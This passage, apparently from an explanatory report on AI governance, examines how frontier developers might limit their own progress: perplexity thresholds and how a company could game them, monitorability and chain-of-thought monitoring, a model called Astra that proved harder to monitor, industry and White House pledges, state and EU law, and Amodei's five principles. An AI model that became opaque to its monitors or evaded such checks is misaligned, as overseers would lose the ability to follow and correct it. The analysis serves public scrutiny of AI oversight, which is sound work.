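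Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a sufficient advance. A limit based on perplexity could take effect early, because developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before they have drawn out any of the model's dangerous skills.

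He also lists perplexity's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Laboratories use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It has an unknown floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and near the floor a tiny improvement may bring a large jump in ability. It also doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, such as letting a model reason at length, which makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

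The last weakness is the most damaging. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is much more capable. If the limit had been on perplexity alone, OpenAI could have made all of that progress without getting any closer to it.

Comparing scores between laboratories is an easier problem to solve, though it is bigger than it may look. Suppose two equally good models give a passage the same total log probability, −200. One developer's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, so their scores per token are 0.80 and 1.00. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model with serious hacking skills. Scoring per character instead of per token would fix this.

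It would not stop a company from choosing its own test. A developer trying to stay within a limit wants a bad score, and it can get one by testing on harder text. To prevent this, an outside body would have to keep a common test text secret and use it to test every company's unrefined models, so each company would have to give that body access to them.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested basing the condition for passing the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can still follow what a model is doing. By that standard the first threshold may come soon, since OpenAI had already found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should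 be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI gave up some advantage by showing its competitors where it stands, but no limit was yet in place.

### Pledges by employees and by presidents

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. Many of them train frontier models for a living, unlike most signatories of the 2023 open letter.

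They promised much less, however. They asked for the option to slow down, but did not say that anyone should use it yet or that they would stop work if nobody built the tools. A signatory who carries on at full speed breaks no promise. The statement is valuable as evidence of what insiders believe. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and readers can cite that against any executive who claims that competition has no effect on safety. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

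On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as self-regulation with four layers of oversight. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the terms, and reports that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty.

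If the companies carry out these terms, outsiders will gain an auditor at each one, including at companies that have published little about their safety work. The reported terms don't set a capability level at which anyone must stop. A company that broke the accord would mainly lose the president's goodwill. That loss may be serious, as Anthropic learned in June when his administration intervened over Fable 5. But his goodwill also depends on what he wants, and he has said he doesn't want to slow AI down.

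### What the law requires of a safety framework

Zhu explains that California's Senate Bill 53 gives a large developer thirty days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also keep a framework and send each update to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the EU. Neither set of rules requires a company to list what it changed, so the unannounced weakenings that Zhu counted could continue under both.

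Neither California's law nor the EU code names a capability at which development has to stop. In California, a company has to halt only if it has promised to in its framework. The EU code goes a little further, because signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. However, they write the criteria and make the judgement themselves. Under Illinois's law on audits, an auditor can establish whether a company followed its framework, which would be a real gain, but can't enforce a halt that the framework doesn't mention.

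California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. Idle chips could cost far more during a two-week halt, so a company that considered only the money would break its promise and pay the fine. The law probably matters mainly because a regulator, and not just outside critics, can say publicly that a company broke it.

Companies can also use a different document to comply with the law from the one they are known for. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, an arrangement Mowshowitz describes as one submission for the law and another "for real". Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework from the site that hosts it, so readers can see the company's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts. It helps to know which document contains a promise before relying on the law to enforce it.

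### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei gave a fuller outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises the five principles:

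1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or let their own staff use it.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A new model can't help to develop more advanced successors for its first 60 to 90 days. This is the legal version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.
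5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

The second, fourth and fifth could each make a company stop or wait, whatever its own framework said. Existing law mostly doesn't do this. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a careless company from lawsuits. Such a company could then lose far more than a fixed fine.

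Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. He can't see how to specify a risk report so that a reluctant company couldn't game it, and the major developers already test their models before release. The hard part is deciding what happens after a bad result, and the outline leaves most of that to an agency that doesn't exist yet. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* argues that a law is more likely in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but notes that Trump could veto it. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

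### Would a law protect incumbents and help China?

Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei's plan would let established developers shut out newcomers. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off.

A law can answer much of the first objection by exempting small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should apply to the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, as American law already does in finance and insurance, rather than to particular models or uses. A start-up would then have no obligations until it became a large developer itself. The waiting period even favours newcomers, since it delays whichever company is ahead. The objection still has some force when a growing company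 first has to hire lawyers to comply, and incumbents would still have the most influence when Congress drafted the details.

The worry about officials is harder to dismiss, because an agency that could extend a waiting period at its discretion would have a power similar to the one the government used against Fable 5. But the government used that power without the legislation Amodei proposes. A statute that required published reasons and allowed an appeal would probably restrain officials more than the present arrangement.

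The other common objection is that Chinese developers would carry on while American ones waited. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. We can roughly check the second claim by estimating how long the lead would last. If each model took 120 days to build and was followed by a 75-day wait, American developers would slow by at most 38 percent. If Chinese developers kept moving at the old American pace, a six-month lead would last about 16 months and a twelve-month lead about 31. The leads would last longer if American researchers kept working with older models during the wait, but shrink faster if Chinese developers sped up or stole model weights.

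So Amodei is right that a wait is feasible for a while, but as the critics say, it can't last indefinitely without some agreement with China. Such an agreement would need the same things as one between companies, above all a way for each side to check whether the other is training models.

### A checklist, applied to Anthropic's 14-day wait

These questions are for somebody who has just read that a company has limited its own work.

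| Question | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|
| Does it stop something the company would otherwise do? | Yes, but only for two weeks, and researchers can use the previous model meanwhile |
| Could the same work continue under another name? | Possibly. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and which models advance the frontier |
| Who outside could notice a breach? | METR's embedded team might. The public usually can't tell when a model finished training |
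| Who can grant an exception? | Anthropic |
| What would a breach cost? | Embarrassment and some of the staff's trust. A fine is possible only if the wait is in a framework that the law covers |
| Can the company weaken it quietly? | It can change the rule when it likes, and it describes the wait as experimental |
| What happens if rivals don't follow? | The rule has no competitor clause, so a faster rival gives Anthropic a motive for dropping it but no ready excuse |

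The wait restrains Anthropic a little, but outsiders can check almost none of it. Anthropic could easily change that by publishing the date each frontier model finishes training and letting METR confirm from the computer logs when researchers first used the model for capability work. Competitors would learn little beyond the date training finished.
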